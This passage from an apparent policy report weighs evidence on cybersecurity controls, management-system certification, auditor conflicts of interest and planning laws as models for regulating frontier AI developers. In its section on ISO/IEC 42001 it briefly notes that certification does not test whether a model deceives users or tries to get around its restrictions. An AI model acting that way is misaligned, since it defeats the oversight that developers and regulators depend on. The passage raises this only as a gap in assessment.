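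Marsh McLennan repeated the exercise two years later in *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025). Hardening still ranked first, followed by endpoint detection and response (EDR, software that watches each computer for signs of an intruder), monitoring, staff training and incident response planning. Firms that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. This is surprising, because firms use a response plan only after an attacker has got in. Rehearsals may help a firm contain an intrusion before it causes a loss, or they may reveal weaknesses that the firm then fixes, which is Marsh's explanation. Selection bias could also explain the difference.

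Comparisons among firms that all have the same control are more useful. EDR use rose from 82% of firms to 91% between the two reports, and MFA became nearly universal, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). Most firms now have these controls, but they still differ in coverage and quality. Each additional 25% of computers with EDR was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach, and phishing-resistant MFA with a 9% lower likelihood than other MFA. For monitoring, Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports stronger results at firms with round-the-clock staff who keep adjusting their detection rules. Careful firms presumably do all of this more, so the bias remains. But a steady decline in breaches as coverage rises is harder to attribute to that bias than a gap between firms with a control and the few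 without it.

The British figures on insurance claims are much larger. According to the NCSC's review for 2023, as quoted by DSIT, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. In 2024, Anne W quoted a figure of 92%, which came from the company that provides the free insurance included with the certificate.

If certification did nothing, uncertified firms would have to be 12.5 times as likely to claim for other reasons to produce a 92% gap in claims. Carelessness alone would hardly account for that. But certified firms get their policy free and may forget they have it, while firms that paid for the same cover will remember it and may have bought it because they expected trouble. In DSIT's survey, organisations that had held a certificate also rated their concern about attacks higher, at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for those that never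 had. Certified organisations thought it highly likely that they would have installed the controls anyway.

In DSIT's survey, the most common main reason for first getting certified, given by 35%, was that government contracts required it. Those firms did not get certified out of concern for security, so their claims would be better evidence of what a compulsory scheme could achieve than the average for all certified firms.

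### Firms that buy security after an attack

Selection bias usually makes controls look better than they are. Surveys also have an equally serious problem that makes controls look worse, because firms often buy security in response to a recent attack.

Suppose 100 of 200 firms have good controls at the start of the year. During the year, attackers hit 20 of the firms with controls and 40 of those without, so the controls halve the risk. After being attacked, 30 of the 40 victims without controls install them. A researcher surveying the firms in December finds 130 with controls, 50 of which were attacked (38%), and 70 without, 10 of which were attacked (14%). The controls therefore appear to have nearly tripled the risk. Woods and Böhme warn more generally in *SoK* that simple statistical comparisons of security and harm give spurious results.

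Gandal, Moore and colleagues found this pattern in Israel and tried to correct for it in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. They used an official survey from 2020 and 2021 that firms were legally required to answer. The survey asked whether a firm had each of 20 security measures and whether it had handled a cyber attack in the past 12 months. In the raw data, each additional measure was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an attack.

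Gandal and colleagues' correction uses an instrumental variable, something that affects how many measures a firm has but has no other connection with attacks. A lottery that gave some firms free security software would be ideal. They used firms' answers to a question about government security guidance from June 2017. They assumed that a firm that had fully implemented the guidance was vigilant and had probably installed its measures before the period the survey asked about. They limited the analysis to the 993 firms that knew of the guidance.

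| | Fully implemented the guidance | Partly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 384 | 609 |
| Average number of measures (of 20) | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Handled an attack | 42% | 49% |

Firms that had implemented the guidance had 1.24 more measures than the others, after adjusting for size, industry and internet use, and their chance of an attack was about 5.8 percentage points lower. The method attributes the whole difference in attacks to the difference in measures, so dividing 5.8 by 1.24 gives a reduction of 4.7 percentage points for each measure.

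Gandal and colleagues repeated the calculation for six basic measures: a strong password policy, up-to-date systems, two-factor authentication, malware detection, no unsupported software, and encryption. Firms that had implemented the guidance were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six. Dividing 5.8 points by 0.154 gives a reduction of about 38 points in the yearly chance of an attack. For a large firm with high revenue that sells online and uses cloud services, having all six would cut that chance from 80% to 42%. By the first calculation, going from 13 measures to 18 would cut it from 81% to 58%.

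Both of these large effects come from the same 5.8-point gap, so they depend heavily on the assumption that vigilance reduces attacks only through the measures being counted. That is hard to accept, because vigilant firms probably also train their staff better and check their settings more often, and the method counts the benefits of that as effects of the measures. The estimate for the six basics is especially unreliable. Firms with all six had 18 measures on average and the rest had 13, so some of the 38 points must come from the other measures.

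Among the study's firms with all six basic measures, 47% of those that had implemented the guidance handled an attack, compared with 65% of those that had not. Gandal and colleagues attribute the gap to timing, because firms in the 65% group often installed the measures after an attack. But the gap could also arise if vigilant firms ran the same measures better.

The study may also understate the benefit. Some firms may have implemented the guidance because they were attacked, so Gandal and colleagues consider their estimate conservative. Vigilant firms may also notice more attacks. The estimate is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the six basics runs from a reduction of 81 points to an increase of 5. "Handling an attack" also included failed attempts, and only about a tenth of the firms that reported an attack said it had harmed them.

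Even so, this is better evidence than a comparison of firms with and without controls, because it accounts for timing. This makes it fairly likely that basic controls reduce attacks, but the drop from 80% to 42% is not a sound basis for predicting what a new rule would achieve.

### Controls adopted under pressure

Two studies of American hospitals are relevant to whether mandatory security measures would work as well as voluntary ones. According to Gandal and colleagues, Angst and others (2017) found that hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach, much as in the raw Israeli data. Kwon and Johnson (2014) considered the order of events and found that hospitals that invested before any breach were less likely to have one later.

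Both studies also considered why hospitals invest. Kwon and Johnson found that early investment helped less when outside pressure prompted it than when it was voluntary. Angst and colleagues found that spending was less effective at hospitals that adopted security largely for show than at those that made it part of their daily work.

This is a warning for anyone who writes a prescriptive rule, since a hospital can buy the required software and then neglect it. But hospitals that act only under pressure probably had weaker management to begin with, so the pressure may not be what made their controls less effective. Even if it was, the firms that need a rule are those that wouldn't install the control voluntarily, and for them the alternative to a badly run control may be no control at all.

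### Which controls have good support

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, 11 of them from industry, of how security measures relate to incidents and losses. Because the studies measured different things, the reviewers looked for controls that consistently ranked highly within individual studies, and two stood out.

The most effective measure was reducing the attack surface, the places where an outsider can try to get in. Firms do this by closing network ports they don't need, switching off risky services and enforcing secure settings. Marsh McLennan's questionnaires and academic scans of large companies' networks both support this finding, and the two methods have different weaknesses. Installing security fixes quickly came second. One insurer found that firms running software no longer supported by its maker were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim. Fixes have become more important since,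 because exploiting software flaws is now the most common way in, according to CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026).

MFA also has good support, though Marsh McLennan's 2023 figures ranked it last of 11 controls. A Microsoft study found that MFA made the takeover of an individual account 99% less likely. Gaps in coverage can explain the difference. A firm that protects 990 of its 1,000 accounts would normally be counted as having MFA, but an attacker needs only one of the other ten. Microsoft was evaluating its own product, which is a reason to doubt the exact figure but probably not that MFA helps.

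Monitoring, including EDR, has the next strongest evidence, though the support is moderate and comes mostly from questionnaires. The evidence on most other controls is thin, partly because researchers study what they can see from outside a firm's network. The incidents in Badva et al. suggest that technical controls need help against phishing, but nobody has good evidence on how much staff training helps.

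Woods and Seymour conclude that rules mandating specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk, because results depend more on how a firm runs a control than on whether it has one. The premise is well supported, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Their review ranks controls and doesn't compare firms under a mandate with firms outside one. A rule can also specify how thoroughly a firm must apply a named control, for instance by requiring phishing-resistant MFA on every account, and an inspector can check whether the firm has done so.

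Their objection is stronger for security fixes. Requiring firms to fix every flaw within a set number of days would waste most of their effort, because attackers exploit only 5% of flaws. They prefer public support such as the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using. A rule could require firms to fix whatever is in the catalogue, which officials could update without rewriting the rule.

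This evidence is mainly about criminals who attack many firms with known techniques and move on when a firm proves difficult. Protection weakens when an attacker has picked a particular target. In a study of Google accounts that Woods and Seymour cite, a prompt on the user's own device stopped 94% of phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. Basic controls still matter against capable attackers, because such attackers used ordinary techniques in the cases that led to Cyber Essentials. But none of these studies measures how well the controls work against an intelligence service prepared to spend months on one company, which is the kind of attacker a frontier AI developer has to expect.

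## Certified management systems

A management-system standard applies the process-based approach to a whole organisation, and an outside assessor can certify that the organisation meets it. The best-known standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 14001 covers environmental management and ISO 45001 covers health and safety at work. ISO/IEC 27001, published jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers information security, and the newer ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI.

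Researchers have compared certified workplaces with uncertified ones in several countries. Certification probably does some good, but less than the simplest comparisons suggest. The benefit depends on what the firm chooses to include and who checks it.

### How a firm gets an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate

An AI developer with 300 employees might seek an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate because its business customers have started to ask for one. It would begin by defining the scope, meaning the parts of the organisation that the management system will cover. The scope doesn't have to be the whole company, so the developer might include the online service through which customers use its models and leave out the research computers on which staff train new ones. It would have to consider how the parts inside the scope depend on the parts outside it, but copies of the model weights on the research computers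 could still fall outside the scope.

Next, the developer sets criteria for scoring risks and for deciding which ones to accept. Many firms rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Suppose the developer decides to act on any score of 12 or more, and rates the impact of an employee stealing model weights at 5. If its managers rate the likelihood at 2, the score is 10 and they can accept the risk, but a likelihood of 3 brings the score to 15 and they have to act. The standard sets neither the scale nor the threshold, so a developer that chose a threshold of 16 could accept the risk in both cases. An assessor would check mainly that the developer had applied its own criteria consistently.

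For a risk it doesn't accept, the developer can add controls, stop the risky activity, or pass some of the loss to someone else, for example by buying insurance. It can take controls from any source, but it must then compare them with Annex A, a reference list of controls, to make sure it hasn't overlooked any. The 2022 edition lists 93, on subjects such as access rights, backups, staff screening and locked rooms. Most are much less specific than the rules in PCI DSS. The entry on cryptography, for instance, calls for rules on using encryption and managing keys, but doesn't specify how strong the encryption must be or which data need it.

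The developer records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs, the reason for each and whether each is in place. The statement also gives a reason for every Annex A control left out. A firm can leave out secure coding if it writes no software, or leave out a control because it judged the related risk acceptable. The managers who own each risk must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains. Although the firm is judging itself, this has some value because a named person has to defend each omission in writing.

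Once the system is running, the developer must audit it internally at planned intervals, using auditors who don't review their own work. Senior managers must review the results and make sure staff correct any failures. These recurring duties address the main weakness shown by the payment-card figures, which is that firms installed controls and then let the testing lapse.

ISO does not issue certificates, so the developer hires a certification body, ideally one that a national accreditation body has approved. The assessors read the developer's documents, then visit to interview staff and examine a sample of records and controls. If they find no serious failure, the developer receives a certificate that lasts three years, with shorter checks at least once a year.

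The certificate shows that the developer has a working process for managing risk within a stated scope. The assessors don't try to break in, so it doesn't show that the developer could stop someone from stealing the model weights, and two certified developers can have very different security. A customer who wants to know more has to read the scope on the certificate and ask for the statement of applicability, which firms often keep confidential.

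Good evidence on whether certified firms have fewer breaches seems scarce. Much of the quantitative research on ISO/IEC 27001 has measured profits and share prices, which listed firms have to publish, whereas they may not detect or disclose a breach. A proper comparison would also have to account for the scope of certification, because a breach in a department outside the certified system is not evidence about that system. Workplace safety has much better data, because injuries are common and many governments require employers to record them.

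### Certification and workplace injuries

OHSAS 18001 was the main international standard for managing workplace health and safety until ISO 45001 replaced it. It required firms to have certain processes and procedures but did not set a maximum injury rate. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied its effect in the United States. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, did the same in Denmark. Macpherson and colleagues studied a similar certificate in Ontario, Canada. All three studies compared certified workplaces or firms with similar uncertified ones.

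| Study | Certified | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues | About 300 workplaces | One similar workplace for each | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses after certification |
| Dyreborg and colleagues | 805 workplaces | 12,297 workplaces | Severe accidents 14% lower two years before certification, 15% lower three years after |
| Macpherson and colleagues | 346 firms | 310 firms | 28% greater reduction in the rate of injuries that kept staff off work |

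The American study found a strong selection effect, with certified workplaces already safer than others before they had a certificate. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022) reports that each additional injury or illness at a workplace was associated with a 21% lower probability of adopting the standard in the next two years. For cases serious enough to keep someone off work, the figure was 36%.

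To remove this selection effect, Viswanathan and colleagues compared changes in injuries instead of injury levels. Suppose injuries at certified workplaces fall from 10 a year to 6, while those at matched workplaces fall from 10 to 7.5. The general trend accounts for the fall to 7.5, and the further fall from 7.5 to 6, a 20% reduction, is attributed to certification. Toffel describes the matching in BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*, which also gives the number of certified workplaces. BSI and Bureau Veritas both sell certification, and certification companies supplied some of the study's data, but the injury figures came from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

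This method accounts for lasting differences between firms, but not for changes that happen at the same time as certification. A new chief executive who cares about safety might replace dangerous machines and apply for a certificate in the same year. The fall in injuries caused by the new machines would then be wrongly attributed to the certificate. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, give some reason to worry about this. They found that certification improved safety at 211 listed American manufacturers, but also sales growth, labour productivity and profitability. Safer work may well make a factory more productive, but it is less obvious why a safety certificate should increase sales, unless customers demand one or the firms were improving in other ways at the same time.

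The Danish study is harder to reconcile with a 20% effect. Severe accidents were already 14% less common at the adopting workplaces two years before certification, and the gap hardly changed afterwards. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the change between them was within about 18% in either direction, so a further 20% fall is unlikely. Dyreborg and colleagues also found no reduction in reportable accidents overall at the three-year mark.

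They point out two possible explanations for the early gap. Safer workplaces may be more likely to seek a certificate, or workplaces may become safer while they prepare for one. In the second case, the management system works, but a study that starts counting at certification misses the benefit. Accident records from five or ten years before certification would help separate these explanations, because preparation could not explain a gap that had always been there.

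In Ontario, Macpherson and colleagues found a benefit in construction but none in other industries or in small firms, and they warn that selection bias may remain even in the construction result. Injuries that required no time off work did not fall. Certification may have prevented mainly the worse accidents, or certified firms may have given light duties to injured staff who would otherwise have taken time off. The American results count against the second explanation, at least for OHSAS 18001, because cases in which an injured worker had to change jobs or do restricted work fell by 24%.

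Together, these studies make it fairly likely that certification prevents some injuries at some firms. The average effect is probably smaller than 20%, given the Danish result and the remaining bias in the other studies.

Part of the benefit presumably comes from the controls that firms install as a result. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a review of 100 studies, 16 of them randomised, found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches. It also found moderate to strong effects from combining measures at the organisational level. If a machine guard is known to prevent most accidents with a saw, a regulator has little reason to wait for each firm to identify the need for it through a risk assessment. The management system is more useful for hazards that the regulator hasn't thought of, and for keeping the guard in place.

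### ISO 14001 and pollution

ISO 14001 works much like ISO/IEC 27001. A facility reviews its effects on the environment, plans improvements, assigns responsibilities and corrects problems. Its flexibility appeals to companies with varied operations. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes how Ford, which had 140 factories in 26 countries, imposed common environmental management practices instead of common equipment or emissions limits. Ford later required its main suppliers to meet the ISO 14001 criteria, again without requiring a specific level of environmental performance.

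Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, tested whether certification helps American facilities obey air-pollution law. Of the 3,709 facilities in their sample, 151 had a certificate by the end of 2001. Potoski and Prakash measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that regulators listed each facility as out of compliance, and estimated that certification reduced this share by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

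Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, an unadjusted difference of only about 1 point. Nearly all of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the statistical adjustment. A 7-point effect would mean that, without certification, the certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 18% of the time, much more than the average uncertified facility.

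Selection into ISO 14001 worked differently than it did for workplace safety. Facilities with perfect records and facilities that were always out of compliance each had about a 1% chance of joining, while those out of compliance about half the time were nearly twice as likely to join. Facilities that received more inspections were also more likely to join. A firm in trouble with its regulator may want a certificate more than a firm with a clean record, in which case a simple comparison would understate the benefit.

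But the adjustment relies on debatable assumptions. Potoski and Prakash assume that a facility's past emissions affect its compliance only by changing its chance of joining ISO 14001. However, a heavy polluter may also have more equipment that can break down and cause it to violate the rules. They report that the result doesn't depend on this assumption, but without it the model has to assume that unmeasured differences between facilities follow a particular statistical distribution. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 14 points.

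A facility can comply fully with American air rules and still emit a great deal, because the rules often require particular equipment and record-keeping. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than others did, after controlling for past emissions and compliance. This is more relevant than evidence about compliance, though it too comes from firms that chose to be certified.

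Ford's suppliers, like the firms that needed Cyber Essentials for government contracts, could provide a better test, since many of them presumably adopted ISO 14001 because a large customer insisted.

### Certificates as advertising

A certificate is useful to a firm partly because other people can see it. Potoski and Prakash interviewed one plant manager who flew an ISO 14001 flag outside the facility and another who mentioned a favourable article in the local newspaper. They consider the reputation that comes with certification one of the standard's strengths, because firms do costly work to earn it that they would not otherwise do. Setting up a system and having it audited could cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

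A management system adopted for good publicity can still be useful, but that motive can affect which problems a firm addresses. *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, which covers up to 159 countries from 1991 to 2005, found that ISO 14001 certification reduced sulphur dioxide emissions in countries with less stringent environmental rules. The study argues that firms use certification strategically to reduce visible air pollution rather than less visible water pollution. A firm that sets its own priorities can focus on visible pollution and still comply with the standard.

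The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied more heavily on reputation in the National Environmental Performance Track, a voluntary programme that ran from 2000 to 2009. Members had to run an environmental management system, substantially comply with the law and make progress towards goals they chose themselves. In return, the EPA praised them publicly and gave them low priority for routine inspections. About 783 facilities took part, and EPA officials described them as top environmental performers.

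Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, tested that description. They examined the membership data and the EPA's screening of applicants, compared five members with five similar non-members, and surveyed many more of both. They found little evidence that members performed better than similar facilities in their industries. Members differed in placing more value on government recognition and more readily seeking contact with officials and local communities, which is why Coglianese and Nash call them "extroverted".

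Failing to find a difference does not show that there was none, and members' results were hard to compare with anyone else's because each member chose its own goals. But the EPA had already rewarded members with fewer inspections, which was unjustified if they were no cleaner than other facilities. A regulator that plans to supervise certified firms less closely should first find out whether they are safer.

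Larger rewards would not have solved the problem. In a review of the study for Jotwell, the law professor Eric Biber notes that the benefits offered were too small to attract most firms. An agency that offered more would have to verify that members were making real additional efforts, and many firms would not find the extra work worthwhile. A compulsory standard does not have to attract members, but someone must still check that firms' management systems exist in practice and not only on paper.

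### Who pays the auditor

Certification bodies have the same conflict of interest as the payment-card scanning firms, because the firm they assess chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on this problem in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Highly polluting factories there had to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator.

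The system already had safeguards that seemed sensible. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their approval every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their approval for inaccurate reports. Yet factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. The price was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably did not take them.

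All 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions entered the experiment. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
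- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their reports were.

At the other factories, which continued to hire their own auditors, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just under it. Auditors at the factories in the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not due to better auditors.

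The factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other factories, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest sites. These sites faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Honest auditing might have achieved little if the regulator had ignored the results.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A regulator that assigned auditors but did not check their work might get a much smaller improvement.

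The method is also harder to apply to management systems. A technician can remeasure a chimney's smoke a week later and compare the numbers, but two assessors may honestly disagree about whether a risk assessment is adequate. A regulator could still send a second team to a random sample of certified firms, or plant known defects and see whether assessors find them, much as Rahaman and colleagues did with the scanning services. Factual matters, such as whether an internal audit took place or a listed control is running, would be the easiest to check this way.

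ISO 14001 appeared to work, while Responsible Care, an American chemical industry programme with similar management requirements, did not seem to reduce members' pollution. Potoski and Prakash suspect that ISO 14001's outside audits explain the contrast. The Gujarat results suggest that having an outside auditor is not enough, because who appoints the auditor, who pays and whether anyone checks the audit can make a very large difference.

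### ISO/IEC 42001 and AI developers

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. An organisation that develops or uses AI follows almost the same steps as under ISO/IEC 27001, from defining the scope to internal audit and management review. It writes an AI policy, sets its own risk criteria, compares its controls with a reference list of 38, and again explains any omitted control in a statement of applicability. The list includes controls on training data quality, technical documentation, monitoring, information for users and suppliers' duties.

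The main addition is an impact assessment, in which the organisation must consider how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society, including people who are not its customers. Without it, a developer might assess only the risks to its own business. That would be a serious gap for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the developer would bear only a small part of the harm.

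Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an accredited assessor had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have obtained certificates for some of their AI products and cloud services, and the list of certified developers has probably grown since. Each certificate applies only to its own scope, so the certificates are not equivalent. A certificate for a cloud service that runs a model may not cover the team that trained the model or the computers that hold the original weights.

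None of the certificates shows that a model passed a particular safety test. Under one of the 38 controls, an organisation defines how it will test its AI systems and what counts as a pass, but the standard does not set the pass mark. An assessor can check that the developer ran the tests it had planned, but does not independently measure whether the model gives useful help with a biological weapon, deceives its users or tries to get around its restrictions. The standard also does not specify which kind of thief the developer's security must be able to stop.

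Another limitation is that assessors visit only about once a year during a certificate's three-year term, while a developer may release several models between visits. This matters less for a factory, where most of the machines an auditor saw last year are still there. If a new model has abilities that none of its predecessors had, certification relies on the developer to detect them through its own process.

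The developers' own safety frameworks fill some of these gaps. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares five of them with international standards on risk management, a narrower subject than the management systems covered by ISO/IEC 42001. The frameworks name particular dangers and set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards. But they often don't explain why a threshold was set at a given level, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards require firms to justify such criteria and to provide enough staff and money for the work, but they are abstract and were not written with frontier AI in mind.

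Ziosi and colleagues also criticise the standards for changing too slowly, since ISO normally reviews its standards every five years. This is a serious problem for a standard that names techniques, but less so for ISO/IEC 42001, because a duty to assess a system's impact on society will not go out of date when developers invent a new way to train models. The standard is likely to last because it leaves the difficult technical decisions to the developer, but for the same reason people can learn little about a model from a certificate.

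A regulator could keep the process but make some of those decisions for the developer. It could require the scope to include every team that trains models and every computer that holds their weights, and set a maximum acceptable level for a few of the worst risks. Because there are so few frontier developers, it could also afford to appoint and pay the assessors itself, though it might struggle to find enough qualified people who don't depend on the industry for work.

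## Laws that require firms to plan for safety

When a law requires planning, careless firms have to plan along with careful ones. Researchers can then compare firms on either side of a state border, or before and after the law took effect, which removes much of the selection bias that weakens studies of ISO standards. Some bias remains because states with worried voters or a history of accidents are more likely to pass such laws.

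### Fourteen states and their toxic chemicals

In the early 1980s, doctors found a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in Woburn, Massachusetts, and many residents blamed toxic contamination. By the end of the decade, campaigners seemed likely to win a ban or phase-out of many chemicals. Industry negotiated with them, and in 1989 the legislature unanimously passed a planning law instead.

As Coglianese and Nash describe it, the law requires a factory to trace how toxic chemicals flow through its site, write a plan for using less of them and report to the state on its planning. A state-authorised planner must certify that the plan is rigorous. But the factory doesn't have to carry out the plan, and the law sets no targets for individual sites. It relies on managers finding changes that they will want to make.

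Fourteen states adopted laws of this kind. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested their effect using several years of records from the same group of just over 31,000 American factories. Like the American study of workplace injuries, Bennear's compared changes instead of levels, which removes the effects of national trends and lasting differences between plants from the estimate.

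Bennear found that plants under the laws reduced their releases more than other plants did and were more likely to reduce pollution at the source, for example by changing a material or a production step. Coglianese and Nash put the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds per facility, or about 27 tonnes. This average is a limited measure of harm because a few very large plants could account for much of it, and because it counts a pound of mild solvent the same as a pound of potent poison.

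The history of the Massachusetts law suggests another explanation for part of the effect. A factory manager who read about Woburn and heard that a ban was coming had good reason to use fewer chemicals, even without a duty to plan. Similar local pressure is less likely to explain the results across all fourteen states.

Changed reporting is a more awkward possibility, because the plants supply the data themselves. A plant has to report a chemical only if it makes or uses more than a threshold amount. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds, a plant that cuts its use from 10,500 to 9,500 pounds can stop reporting, and its recorded releases of that chemical fall to zero. Bennear therefore also examined whether plants under the laws reported fewer chemicals. The increase in source reduction suggests that something changed inside the plants, but they also report source reduction themselves, and a plant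 that has just written a plan may just be describing its efforts more fully.

*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) avoided the threshold problem by covering only chemicals whose thresholds stayed the same and nearly 6,500 plants that reported every year from 1988 to 2003. It estimated that a broader set of state programmes, including technical advice, training, grants and penalties for failing to report, reduced releases by 11% to 15%. This makes it more plausible that mild measures of this kind can reduce pollution, although the estimate is not specific to planning laws.

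Bui and Kapon also found that filing fees and non-reporting penalties affected releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, an earlier paper on such programmes, notes that better monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. Bennear's estimate may be too low, because plants outside the fourteen states could have benefited from the planning done inside them. Bui and Kapon found that knowledge of pollution prevention methods spread through industries across state lines.

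The planning laws therefore probably reduced pollution. How long the benefit lasts depends on which improvements the plans identify. Cheap savings run out, but participants at a Harvard workshop organised by Coglianese and Nash expected some of the largest gains to come later, when a company next redesigns a product or process. Many also thought the most significant improvements require large investments, which a duty to plan would not bring about by itself.

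Laws that specify technology can also have little effect. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* examined American technology-based standards for toxic air pollution and estimated that they led to little or no additional reduction by oil refineries, drug makers and wood-furniture factories.

Large customers can also make planning compulsory, as Ford did when it required its main suppliers to meet ISO 14001. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 factories by Richard Andrews and colleagues. Factories that had adopted an environmental management system because a customer insisted reported more improvement in energy use, recycling and spills than factories without a system. The two groups did not differ significantly in other respects. Managers reported these results themselves, so they are weaker evidence than Bennear's.

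### Food and chemical plants

Food producers plan for safety using a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A factory that makes cooked burgers would list the hazards at each step, such as bacteria in the raw beef or metal fragments from the grinder. It would then identify the steps where it can control these hazards, such as cooking and metal detection, and set a limit for each, such as a minimum temperature at the centre of the burger. Staff would check every batch against the limits, follow a prepared procedure when a batch fails, and keep records. American regulators issued rules requiring HACCP for seafood in 1995, for meat and poultry in 1996 and for juice in 2001.

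HACCP is more concrete than most management systems because it produces numbers that an inspector can check the same day. Regulators have also taken some choices away from firms. The juice rule, for example, requires a treatment that reduces the most resistant harmful germ by a factor of 100,000. A producer can choose how to achieve this, but can't decide that a smaller reduction is enough.

The Department of Agriculture's tests found *Salmonella* on about 20% of chicken carcasses before the meat rule and about 11% in 1998, the year it took effect in large plants. By 2005 the figure had risen to about 16%, although plants still had to have HACCP plans. The department did not choose plants at random for these tests, so the years are not strictly comparable. It also introduced limits on *Salmonella* at the same time as the planning duty, so the early fall is not clear evidence that planning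 worked. A better test would compare changes at plants just above and just below the rule's size cutoffs, because small plants started a year after large ones and very small plants a year after that.

Chemical regulators wanted to prevent much rarer events, such as catastrophic leaks. In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and during the 1980s American plants had more than a dozen accidents that could have been disastrous. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a process-safety rule in 1992, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its own in 1996. The EPA rule requires a plant to list its hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophic accident could happen, and write a prevention plan. Unlike a Massachusetts factory, the plant must also carry out its plan.

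In research that Coglianese and Nash summarise, Paul Kleindorfer analysed nearly 2,000 accidents across more than 15,000 chemical facilities and found that economic conditions, regulation and pressure from local communities all affected accident rates. These findings help a regulator decide which plants to inspect, but they don't show how many accidents the same plants would have had without the planning rules. A plan that prevents small leaks also doesn't necessarily prevent a disaster like Bhopal.

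One workshop participant guessed that the agency's rule required close to 100,000 hours of management time a year for paperwork, or less than seven hours for each of the 15,000 facilities. That time would be easy to justify if the plans prevented even one major accident, but a manager could also spend it filling in forms without learning anything new about the plant.

### When disasters are too rare to count

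Disasters in high-hazard industries and thefts of model weights are both too rare to show whether a rule works. If a disaster happens every 20 years on average, the chance of 20 years without one is 37%. A rule that halved the rate of disasters would raise that chance only to 61%.

The National Academy of Sciences' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) examines how to choose between types of rule, using pipelines and offshore oil in four countries as cases. It does not rank one type above the others, and it finds that claims about their merits are too often anecdotal and that systematic research is lacking. It favours management duties where the danger comes from interactions peculiar to one site that a regulator could not anticipate, provided that the regulator can judge the firm's work and the firm is capable of doing it. It also advises regulators to consider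 combining these duties with specific rules.

Pipelines show how regulators and firms might divide the work. They differ in age, material, contents and surrounding soil, and some older ones are the wrong shape for the inspection devices that travel through newer pipes. But many share certain hazards. A service that excavators call before they dig protects both urban and rural pipelines, and an electrical method of slowing corrosion works on both coated and uncoated pipes. A regulator can require controls like these of every operator and have each one plan for what is unusual about its own network. Even this limited planning may be too much for the smallest operators. About 600 American gas distribution systems serve fewer than 1,000 customers, and small operators have fewer than two dozen employees on average.

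American offshore regulators relied mostly on specific technical rules until the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers. Investigators criticised the rules for addressing hazards one at a time and neglecting how equipment and people interact. Other critics thought the rules encouraged operators to complete a checklist and do no more. Officials had proposed a compulsory safety management system in 2006 but did not finalise the requirement until six months after the explosion.

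At first the regulator let operators audit their own systems. It found that operators were more interested in documenting a system than using it, and tended to adopt standard packages instead of designing systems for their own operations. The regulator then required outside audits. It could not accredit the auditors itself, so it left that to a centre run by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association. The industry therefore still had a say in who audited it.

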